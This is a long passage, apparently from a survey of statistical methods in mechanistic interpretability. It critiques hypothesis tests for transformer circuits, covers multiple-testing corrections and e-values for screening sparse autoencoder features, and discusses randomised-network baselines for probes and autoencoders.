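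The test is very easy to pass when the random circuits are the same size as the published one. In Conmy and colleagues' version, the indirect object circuit has 1,041 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges, or about 3%. A random circuit of that size, with every edge equally likely to be chosen, would include only about 33 of those 1,041 edges. Hardly anyone would expect such a circuit to identify indirect objects, so Meehl's complaint about the nil null applies here too.

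Shi and colleagues call this version easier but important, and they also tested the circuits against larger random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2, were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. This means that removing a random tenth of the model's edges changed the behaviour more than removing everything outside the published circuit. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% as many edges as the whole model.

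Shi and colleagues reason that, if the published circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on a task, a large random circuit should be as faithful only when it contains the whole published circuit. If each edge independently had a 90% chance of being in the random circuit, the probability that it contained all 37 docstring edges would be 0.9^37, or about 2%. For the 262 edges of the greater-than circuit, the probability would be about one in a trillion. The true probabilities differ because edges along the same path enter the random circuit together. A circuit cannot be expected to beat random circuits that contain it, so Shi and colleagues treat one minus the probability of containment as the highest quantile that makes sense.

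They plotted the win rate and the chance of containing the circuit against the size of the random circuits. The win rate fell roughly as the chance of containment rose. They conclude that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, because the two had similar win rates but different chances of containment. This comparison seems more informative than the test, since it checks a prediction about the whole curve instead of a single threshold.

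Random circuits are still the wrong comparison for most disputes between researchers, which are usually about two plausible circuits. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a naive one that left out two of the seven classes of heads, those that take over when the name movers are ablated and those that make the right name less likely. The naive circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.1, comparable to that of the full circuit, so it would very likely pass the sufficiency test too. Wang and colleagues preferred the full circuit because the naive circuit and the model often behaved differently when they knocked out the same heads in both.

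*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 160 tests on how circuits function, of which 38 were significant after correction for the number of tests. Those 38 include all six tests on random baselines but none of the 20 on circuit quality.

The partial necessity test also depends on the choice of random circuits. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the part of the model outside the published circuit, knocking out the published circuit did significantly more damage than knocking out a random one on all four tasks. When they drew random circuits of the same size from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed the test.

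Tests with larger random circuits also showed that, for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the published circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. The reason is probably that a model with every connection replaced produces its normal output for the corrupted prompt. In the indirect object task, that prompt contains other names, so "Mary" and "John" should get similar logits. Replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which can push the logit difference below zero, further from the model's usual score. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from knocking a circuit out is not enough to judge its quality.

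The researcher chooses the size of the random circuits, the part of the model they come from, the quantile and the replacement values, and each choice can change the test's result. Shi and colleagues themselves mention the risk of p-hacking, or trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired p-value. A "significant" result is therefore convincing only if the researcher fixed these choices before seeing any results.

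### Tests that an ideal circuit should pass

The other three tests compare the circuit with an ideal. In the results below, the second column is the share of inputs on which the circuit outscored the model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.24, fail | p = 0.01, fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 0.07, fail | p = 0.000, fail | fail |
| Induction | 0.03, fail | p = 0.669, pass | pass |
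| Docstring | 0.10, fail | p = 0.01, fail | reports conflict |
| Tracr (both) | not computed, counted as a pass | p = 1.000, pass | pass |

In the main results table of Shi and colleagues' paper, a tick must mean that a circuit passed a test. The caption wrongly explains it as a rejected null hypothesis. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis, and the appendix says that keeping the null hypothesis counts as passing.

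The conflict over the docstring circuit is harder to settle. The table and the main text say that it passed the minimality test. The appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differed significantly from the reference. The notes to Blei Lab's *Circuitry*, the software for the paper, mention that some results changed after a code rewrite and a change in how edges are counted. One statement may be left over from before these changes, but the notes do not mention the docstring circuit.

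#### Equivalence

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model. An equally good circuit should do so about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allow a margin of 10 percentage points on either side. None of the trained circuits came near that range. The indirect object circuit was the closest, scoring higher than the model on 24% of the inputs, which would be 12 of 50 prompts. For that result, the formula in their appendix gives a p-value of about 0.013.

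A circuit passes this test if the null hypothesis is not rejected, so having less data makes it easier to pass. If the indirect object circuit had been tried on only 20 prompts and had won on 5, about the same share as before, the p-value would be about 0.13 and the circuit would pass. Showing that a difference is negligible requires the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is large enough to matter.

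The test also ignores the size of each difference. A circuit that scores 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt fails because it wins on none of them, while one that scores 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. The Tracr circuits show the problem most clearly. They match their models exactly and so never score higher, which makes their share of wins 0, the same as for a circuit that always does worse. Shi and colleagues write that the null hypothesis is true in this case but that the test cannot be applied. By their definition, however, the null hypothesis is false for a perfect copy, because its share of wins is 0 rather than one half. Counting each tie as half a win would fix this.

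The four proportions are more useful than the verdicts. They show that all four circuits usually do worse than their models, though the indirect object circuit does so less consistently than the others. The average gap in logits or probabilities would have shown how much worse the circuits do.

#### Minimality

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges. To test an edge, Shi and colleagues remove it and record the average absolute change in the circuit's score. They need to compare this with the change an unnecessary edge would cause, but they don't know which edges are unnecessary. So they add a random path to the circuit, assume that the path contributes nothing, and remove one of its new edges. Repeating this thousands of times gives a reference distribution of changes. This part of the design is ingenious because it replaces an arbitrary cut-off with a measured one.

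The decision rule can give odd results. The null hypothesis is that more than 90% of the added edges matter less than the circuit edge, and if it is rejected, the circuit edge counts as unnecessary. With 10,000 added edges, a circuit edge that mattered more than 88% of them would count as unnecessary, even after a correction for testing about 1,000 edges at once, though most people would call it borderline.

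Conversely, when the added edges do almost nothing, an edge can stand out from them and still have a negligible effect. Shi and colleagues report that the reference changes for the docstring circuit were all close to zero. They say this is why they could remove some of its edges without affecting faithfulness, although their main text describes the circuit as minimal.

They also removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important, and measured faithfulness as they went. The greater-than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges and the indirect object circuit about 20% with little effect. By Conmy and colleagues' edge counts, that would be about 130 and 210 edges, though the new way of counting may have changed the totals. Faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges from the indirect object circuit, partly because that circuit includes heads that make the right name less likely.

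The two percentages are effect sizes, and they show a difference between the circuits that the test result does not. Both circuits fail the minimality test, but about half of one and a fifth of the other appear to be superfluous.

### The independence test and missed detections

If a circuit fully accounts for a model's performance on a task, the rest of the model should contribute nothing. Shi and colleagues turn this into a null hypothesis of independence, under which the score of the rest of the model on a prompt does not help predict the full model's score on that prompt.

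They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For every pair of prompts, a function called a kernel converts the difference between the model's two scores into a similarity, which is near 1 for close scores and falls towards 0 for distant ones. A kernel does the same for the remainder's scores. HSIC is high if pairs of prompts with similar scores from the model also tend to have similar scores from the remainder. Unlike a correlation, it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

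They shuffle the model's scores among the prompts, which destroys any relationship, and recompute HSIC many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real data. For greater-than, they report it as 0.000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of such p-values, which keeps the type I error rate at or below the stated level. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.001 instead of zero.

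The induction and indirect object circuits both have an HSIC of 0.001, but induction passes with a p-value of 0.669 and the indirect object circuit fails with 0.01. Sample size does not explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues used 40 sequences for induction and probably 50 prompts for the indirect object task. Rounding explains a small part of it. A printed 0.001 can be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so one value may be up to three times the other.

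The kernel matters more. It has a setting called the bandwidth, ρ, which determines how far apart two scores must be to count as dissimilar. For the common Gaussian kernel, when the bandwidth is much larger than the spread of the scores,

HSIC ≈ (covariance / ρ²)²,

where the covariance is between the model's scores and the remainder's. Suppose that both sets of scores are probability differences with a standard deviation of 0.1 and are perfectly correlated. Their covariance is 0.01. With a bandwidth of 1, HSIC is about 0.0001, which prints as 0.000. So a score of 0.000 is compatible with complete dependence, and this may be what happened with greater-than, where HSIC is 0.000 and the p-value is 0.000 as well.

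Because the paper does not give the bandwidth and the tasks use different units, readers cannot tell from its HSIC values how much task information each remainder still carries, or whether one carries more than another. The p-values are easier to interpret, since shuffling leaves the units and the bandwidth unchanged, but they measure only the strength of the evidence that some dependence exists. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores would at least have measured the linear part of the relationship on a familiar scale.

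It is also unclear what a pass or a failure means. "Mary" might be a more common name than "John", which would raise the logit difference for both the model and the remainder, even if the remainder could not tell who gave what to whom. Their scores would then be dependent although only the circuit performed the task. The Tracr circuits come from compiled transformers, which should solve their tasks on every input. Their scores therefore hardly vary, and a constant score is independent of everything, so these circuits would pass the independence test even if the remainder could also do the task perfectly. They were meant to validate the tests, but they provide almost no validation of the independence and equivalence tests.

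Induction is the only trained circuit that passed, and the conditions may have favoured it. Conmy and colleagues' automatic search found the circuit using zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues also used zero ablation to test it. A bigger concern is that 40 sequences may be too few. If each sequence counts as one observation, an ordinary correlation test at the 0.05 level would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 47% of the time. The HSIC test's power also depends on the kernel, and may be higher or lower than this. The p-value of 0.669 gives no sign of dependence in these sequences, but the test could easily have missed a modest dependence.

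Shi and colleagues admit that they did not study the type II error of the equivalence and independence tests, even though a circuit passes both when the null hypothesis is not rejected. Without that error rate, we can't tell how strongly a pass supports a circuit. They could have estimated it by deliberately damaging a known circuit, for example by moving a few of its edges into the remainder, and counting how often each test detected the damage. More data alone would not fix the independence test, because its null hypothesis is exact independence, a nil null, and with enough sequences the induction circuit would very probably fail too.

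## Testing thousands of components at once

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that other researchers had already proposed. Many studies start with no candidate and screen everything in a layer. The components they screen are often features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept. A popular autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for a single layer, far too many to study by hand, so the researcher has to choose which to pursue and would like to know how many of those choices are false positives.

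The need to test thousands of components at once is the strongest practical argument for significance thresholds. If none of the 24,576 features were related to the task, a test at the 0.05 level would select about 1,229 of them. A list of effect sizes would not reveal the problem, because the largest of that many noisy estimates would typically lie about four standard errors from zero even if every true effect were zero. *High-Dimensional Statistics* calls on statisticians to develop methods for screening thousands of neurons at once.

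### The dead salmon

Brain researchers ran into this problem earlier. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and researchers usually run a separate test on each one. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

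Sixteen of 8,064 voxels were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, about eight would pass by chance on average. Bennett and colleagues had also ignored any group smaller than three voxels, but that gave little protection, since neighbouring voxels have similar signals and false positives tend to occur together. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed level of 0.25.

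A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would produce about 130 false positives. For a later full paper, Bennett and colleagues checked the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that about a quarter had not corrected for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after their salmon study, reports similar false findings in networks with random weights.

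### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

Suppose a researcher ablates ten heads and gets a p-value for each. If no head has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Statisticians call this the familywise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. With 24,576 features, the limit would be about 0.000002. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, but it misses many real effects.

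Someone looking for leads can usually tolerate a few false ones, provided they are a small part of the list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the selected results, counted as zero when nothing is selected. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate at or below a chosen level α:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit (i / m) × α.
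3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and select it along with all the smaller ones.

With ten invented p-values and α = 0.05, the results are:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | select | select |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | select | select |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | – | select |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | – | select |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | – | select |
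| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.230 | 0.040 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.045 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | – | – |

Without correction, six heads would pass. Bonferroni selects two and Benjamini-Hochberg selects five. The fourth head's p-value is above its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still selects that head because the fifth head's p-value is within its limit.

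The limits are based on the expected number of false positives, which is at most m × t for a cut-off of t. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false positives within 5%. A cut-off of 0.024 selects five heads and gives at most 0.24 expected false positives, or 4.8%. A cut-off of 0.041 selects six and gives at most 0.41, or 6.8%, which is too high. The guarantee applies to the average over many such studies, so the false share in this list of five could be zero, 20% or more.

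The procedure also assumes something about how the tests are related. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the known conditions as independence or a particular kind of positive dependence. Features measured on the same prompts are not independent, and some may compete with each other. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), the worst kind of dependence can multiply the false discovery rate by roughly the logarithm of the number of tests.

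A stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, allows for any dependence among the tests by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. That sum is 2.9 for ten heads and 10.7 for 24,576 features. With ten heads, only the first head in the table would remain significant. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this version for 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons, where uncorrected tests at 0.05 could produce about 316 false discoveries.

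### E-values and stopping early

Another solution is to replace the p-value with an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the amount a bettor has after staking $1 against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect a profit, and the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

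For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that ablating a feature lowers the logit difference on at most half of all prompts. The researcher starts with $1 and, before each prompt, bets 40% of their money that the logit difference will fall. A fall multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other result multiplies it by 0.6. If falls happen half the time, the average multiplier is 1. After 20 prompts with 16 falls, the researcher has 1.4^16 × 0.6^4 ≈ $28, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis.

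The researcher may stop at any time, even because the results so far look good. Under the null hypothesis, every bet is fair or unfavourable regardless of what came before, so no stopping rule can make the game profitable on average. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, even if the researcher checks after every prompt and never stops. Patra and Jha's simulation showed that ordinary p-values lack this protection. Asiaee applies the same idea to confidence intervals.

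A second researcher can also continue where the first stopped and multiply the e-values, as long as each new bet is fair given the earlier results. In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) see this as a major advantage. An e-value of 3 is weak evidence, but a later experiment can build on it, whereas a p-value of 0.1 is hard to reuse if it influenced the decision to run the later experiment.

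The disadvantage of e-values is lower power. An ordinary one-sided test of 16 falls in 20 gives p = 0.006, while converting the e-value to a p-value gives 1/28, or about 0.035. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often detect more when their assumptions hold.

To screen K features, Wang and Ramdas sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K / (kα), and select the top k features. This procedure, called e-BH, keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are false, at or below α under any dependence. Each false selection adds 1/k to the false share. Its e-value e is at least K / (kα), so 1/k is at most αe / K. The average of e is at most 1 for a true null hypothesis, and there are at most K of those, so the expected false share is at most α. Dependence does not affect this bound because the average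 of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the features are related.

### Which autoencoder features survive

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) used e-BH to test which features of GPT-2 small are causally necessary for the indirect object task, meaning that ablating them harms the behaviour. Khera built up an e-value for each of 89 candidate features from paired ablations, and six passed at the 0.05 level. The e-BH rule requires each of those six to have an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05), or about 297, which is strong evidence that ablating the feature has some effect. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false selections with any of ten random seeds.

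Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but hard to judge without knowing how many of the 83 rejected candidates also have fitting interpretations. If most of them do, five out of six is no better than picking candidates at random.

Khera also tried a rival method, knockoffs, on the same data, and it recovered nothing. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, had introduced knockoffs to this field. The researcher generates a fake copy of each feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the label. A regression then predicts the label from the real features and the copies together. Each feature's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of very negative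 scores estimates how many useless features have very positive ones. The rule selects features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ α.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used them to predict whether 4,096 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. With α = 0.1, the rule selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to pass a threshold does not show that a feature is useless. The labels also came from the dataset, not the model's output, so the test shows that the 129 features are associated with sentiment but gives no evidence that the network uses them.

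The formula may explain Khera's result. Even if no score is very negative, 1 divided by the number of selected features has to be at most α, so at α = 0.05 the rule must select at least 20 features or none. If Khera used this rule at the same level, and only about six features matter, knockoffs had almost no chance of finding them. Khera also generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are zero on most tokens. The comparison shows that e-BH is better suited to short lists, but it is not evidence against the six features.

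### Predictions fixed in advance

Corrections work only if the researcher counts every test, including the ones that led nowhere. Writing down the predictions and thresholds beforehand makes that count visible. For *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits in GPT-2 small, the researchers, for example, fixed their analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists fourteen predictions and the researchers' confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

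*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) makes this a formal requirement. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, tests it on networks that weren't used to form it, intervenes on the mechanism, and then checks whether the claim holds under new conditions. Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of that state that stay the same regardless of input.

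Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed the thresholds fixed in advance. Reporting the failures helps readers evaluate the successes, because it shows how many hypotheses were tested. On 300 fresh networks, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that its score ranked a network with the predicted outcome above one without it in 97% of pairs. Because the networks were trained separately, the result also covers variation between training runs.

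In the intervention stage, Bugaud altered the weights behind the mechanism, and the behaviour broke in all 393 cases. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴², adds very little to that count. If the cases are independent, the count alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 99.1% to 100% for the true rate. The p-value depends on the null hypothesis, which the abstract does not state. It would be about 10⁻¹¹⁸ under a null hypothesis that half of all interventions break the behaviour, and about 10⁻¹⁸ under one that 90% do.

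In that last case, the p-value would still be tiny if equally large changes elsewhere in the network broke the behaviour 90% of the time, though the mechanism would then hardly be special. Readers therefore need to know the difference between 100% and the rate for such control interventions. Bugaud controlled for confounds, so the experiment may well support the claim, but the exponent is not a good measure of how strongly. Wang and Ramdas note that extremely small p-values in genetics often reflect an imperfect statistical model. Here, for example, a model would be imperfect if it treated several interventions on the same network as independent.

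### Ranking by effect size

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the problem that the corrections are meant to solve. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting its sign or size wrong. Bonferroni widens the confidence intervals but leaves the estimates where they are. Gelman and colleagues would move the estimates instead, using a model in which all the effects come from a common distribution. In the simplest case,

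shrunken effect = average + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (estimate − average),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the average effect is zero and τ is 0.05 logits. One head has an estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08, and another has 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. The first shrinks to 0.056 and the second to 0.086, so the more precise estimate now ranks higher. Unlike a raw ranking, this one does not favour heads whose estimates are large only because they are noisy.

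A researcher with time to study 20 features can take the 20 with the largest shrunken effects without setting a significance level. This method depends on the assumed distribution of effects. If most features do nothing and a few do a lot, a normal distribution may shrink the important ones too far. Gelman and colleagues accept that controlling the false discovery rate may make sense in genetics, where there are a few real effects among a huge number of zeros. Screening autoencoder features is probably closer to genetics than to their own example, a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Controlling an error rate is also more useful when the list of features is itself the result, or when software passes the list on without anyone checking each feature.

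But effects selected at a controlled error rate can still be too small to matter. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to a single word and measured the change in that word's logit. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the effect was significant in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model. For one autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the effect was significant in 24 of 25 layers, but the average change in the earliest quarter of the layers was only 0.006 logits, which changes the odds of the word by about 0.6%.

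A large effect size can mislead as well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* compares 24,576 features on prompts where GPT-2 small failed the indirect object task and prompts where it succeeded. After a strict familywise correction, 146 features were still significant. The one with the largest effect was on average 2.93 standard deviations more active on failures, so a significance threshold and a ranking by effect size would both have selected it. It responded to "the keys", the object in 45 of the 300 prompts, and the model failed on 42 of those. When the researchers removed the feature, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of rising. In four other random samples of prompts, a different feature came first each time, though the model still had trouble with "the keys" in every sample.

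## Choosing the baseline: trained networks against randomised ones

A probe can score far above chance on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a copy of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. A simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

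A probe can detect sentiment in an untrained transformer because random weights preserve much of the input. The transformer gives each token its own random vector, and its layers pass much of that vector on, so the average activation over a sentence still carries information about its words. Researchers train the probe on labelled sentences, so it can learn to associate the activations produced by "awful" with negative sentiment and those produced by "wonderful" with positive sentiment. The network only has to produce different activations for different words, because the probe learns about sentiment from the labels.

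Suppose a probe scores 75% on a trained network and 70% on a random one, where guessing gives 50%. The random network accounts for 20 of the trained network's 25 points above chance, so only 5 could be due to what the trained network learned. With enough sentences, the 25 points would be highly significant, but they would still be the wrong number to report for a claim about a learned mechanism. The random network is a computational null, a baseline made by altering the network to destroy the claimed mechanism.

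### Saliency maps and control tasks

An early use of such baselines was to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised trained classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Maps based on plain gradients and on a method called GradCAM did change. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave much the same maps no matter how many layers were random.

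*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that this result depends on the images. It uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight whichever object decides the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this check. The earlier failure therefore does not show that Guided Backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned.

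For probes, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a baseline that leaves the network alone and changes the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they give every distinct word a random label and keep it fixed, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

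Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, so their scores depended less on memorisation.

For quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio instead. The researchers shuffled the right answers to geographical questions, trained a probe on the shuffled data, and averaged the error over ten repetitions. The effect size is

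error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task).

If a probe misplaced cities by 1,200 km on average, and by 2,000 km after shuffling, the error reduction would be 0.4.

A probe may need more than one control. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) use an activation vector from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching it in will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can detect position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B,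 so position alone cannot explain their success.

Control tasks have their own weakness, because a high control score may reflect informative activations as well as a flexible probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that obtains part-of-speech labels by prompting the language model. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the random labels. The objection is fair, because each random label depends only on the word, so any activations that identify the word also determine its label.

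### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty, since researchers often judge them by how easily people or language models can explain their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

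- The trained model.
- A model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, left in place.
- The model as it was before the first step of training.
- A noise control, with trained weights but a new random vector for every token each time it occurs.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read text that activated each feature and wrote an explanation. Using only the explanation, it then judged whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgements, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

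Trained and random models scored much closer to each other than to the noise control, which scored near chance. Autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. The similarity held across model sizes and several autoencoder settings.

Heap and colleagues plot the average scores as curves, but they also print individual scores for two randomly chosen features from every fourth layer of the largest model. The averages of those scores give a rough idea of the sizes:

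| Pythia-6.9B | Explanation score, layers 0–12 | Explanation score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Before training | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Each average covers only eight features, and the explanation scores have standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.04. Over all 16 features, the trained model averages 0.85 and the untrained one 0.84. Both look excellent compared with a chance level of 0.5.

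Token entropy, in the last two columns, measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, and is zero for a feature that responds to only one. In the untrained model it stays low throughout, because most features respond to one word or word fragment, such as "papers". These features are the easiest to explain. The trained model's later layers have features that respond to many tokens, such as one for the numbers in street addresses, which had an explanation score of 0.96. Heap and colleagues found that only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high explanation score.

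They suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The features z are unchanged and only their directions differ, so we can still use an autoencoder to look for them. Toy experiments suggest that random networks may also add some sparse structure, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is larger.

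The first version of the paper concluded that sparse autoencoders may provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revised version claims only that a high average explanation score does not prove that an autoencoder has found learned computations. The evidence supports this narrower claim, since token entropy does separate the trained model from the random ones. Researchers at Anthropic had also tried a one-layer transformer with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token features there too, but could not make much sense of the rest.

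### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained language model and randomises the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction in activation space. Two of the paper's baselines fix either the encoder or the decoder at random values and train the rest. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

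These are the results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing means predicting a concept from the single best feature, and guessing scores 0.50. Editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
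| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, uniform directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Random encoder, directions resembling the activations | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

The probing column shows why chance is a poor baseline. The trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above chance, but one with random feature directions scores 0.19 above it. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

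Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure. No single baseline in their table matches the trained autoencoder on all three, and the random decoder scores far lower on editing. They also ran significance tests with three training seeds per variant. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the comparisons that were not significant are inconclusive.

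The soft-frozen baseline also leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. A direction d can satisfy the constraint and still be

d = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned direction),

where the two parts are at right angles. It then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the learned direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given real feature, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a fact. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which caps the alignment at about 0.31, editing fell only to 0.681. So the objection weakens their case without removing it.

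The last two rows of the table differ only in how the random directions were drawn. Training the encoder improves editing by 0.08 over one of these baselines and by 0.32 over the other. A paper that reported only one baseline could make the same autoencoder look nearly useless or impressive, depending on which one.

Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. This result does not depend on the choice of null, because the recovered features could be checked against the true ones.

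A small gap between a trained autoencoder and a baseline can also mean that the measure is noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of its measures failed several checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them at all. Compared with what researchers had assumed, the other measures varied more when rerun on the same autoencoder and were worse at telling autoencoders apart.

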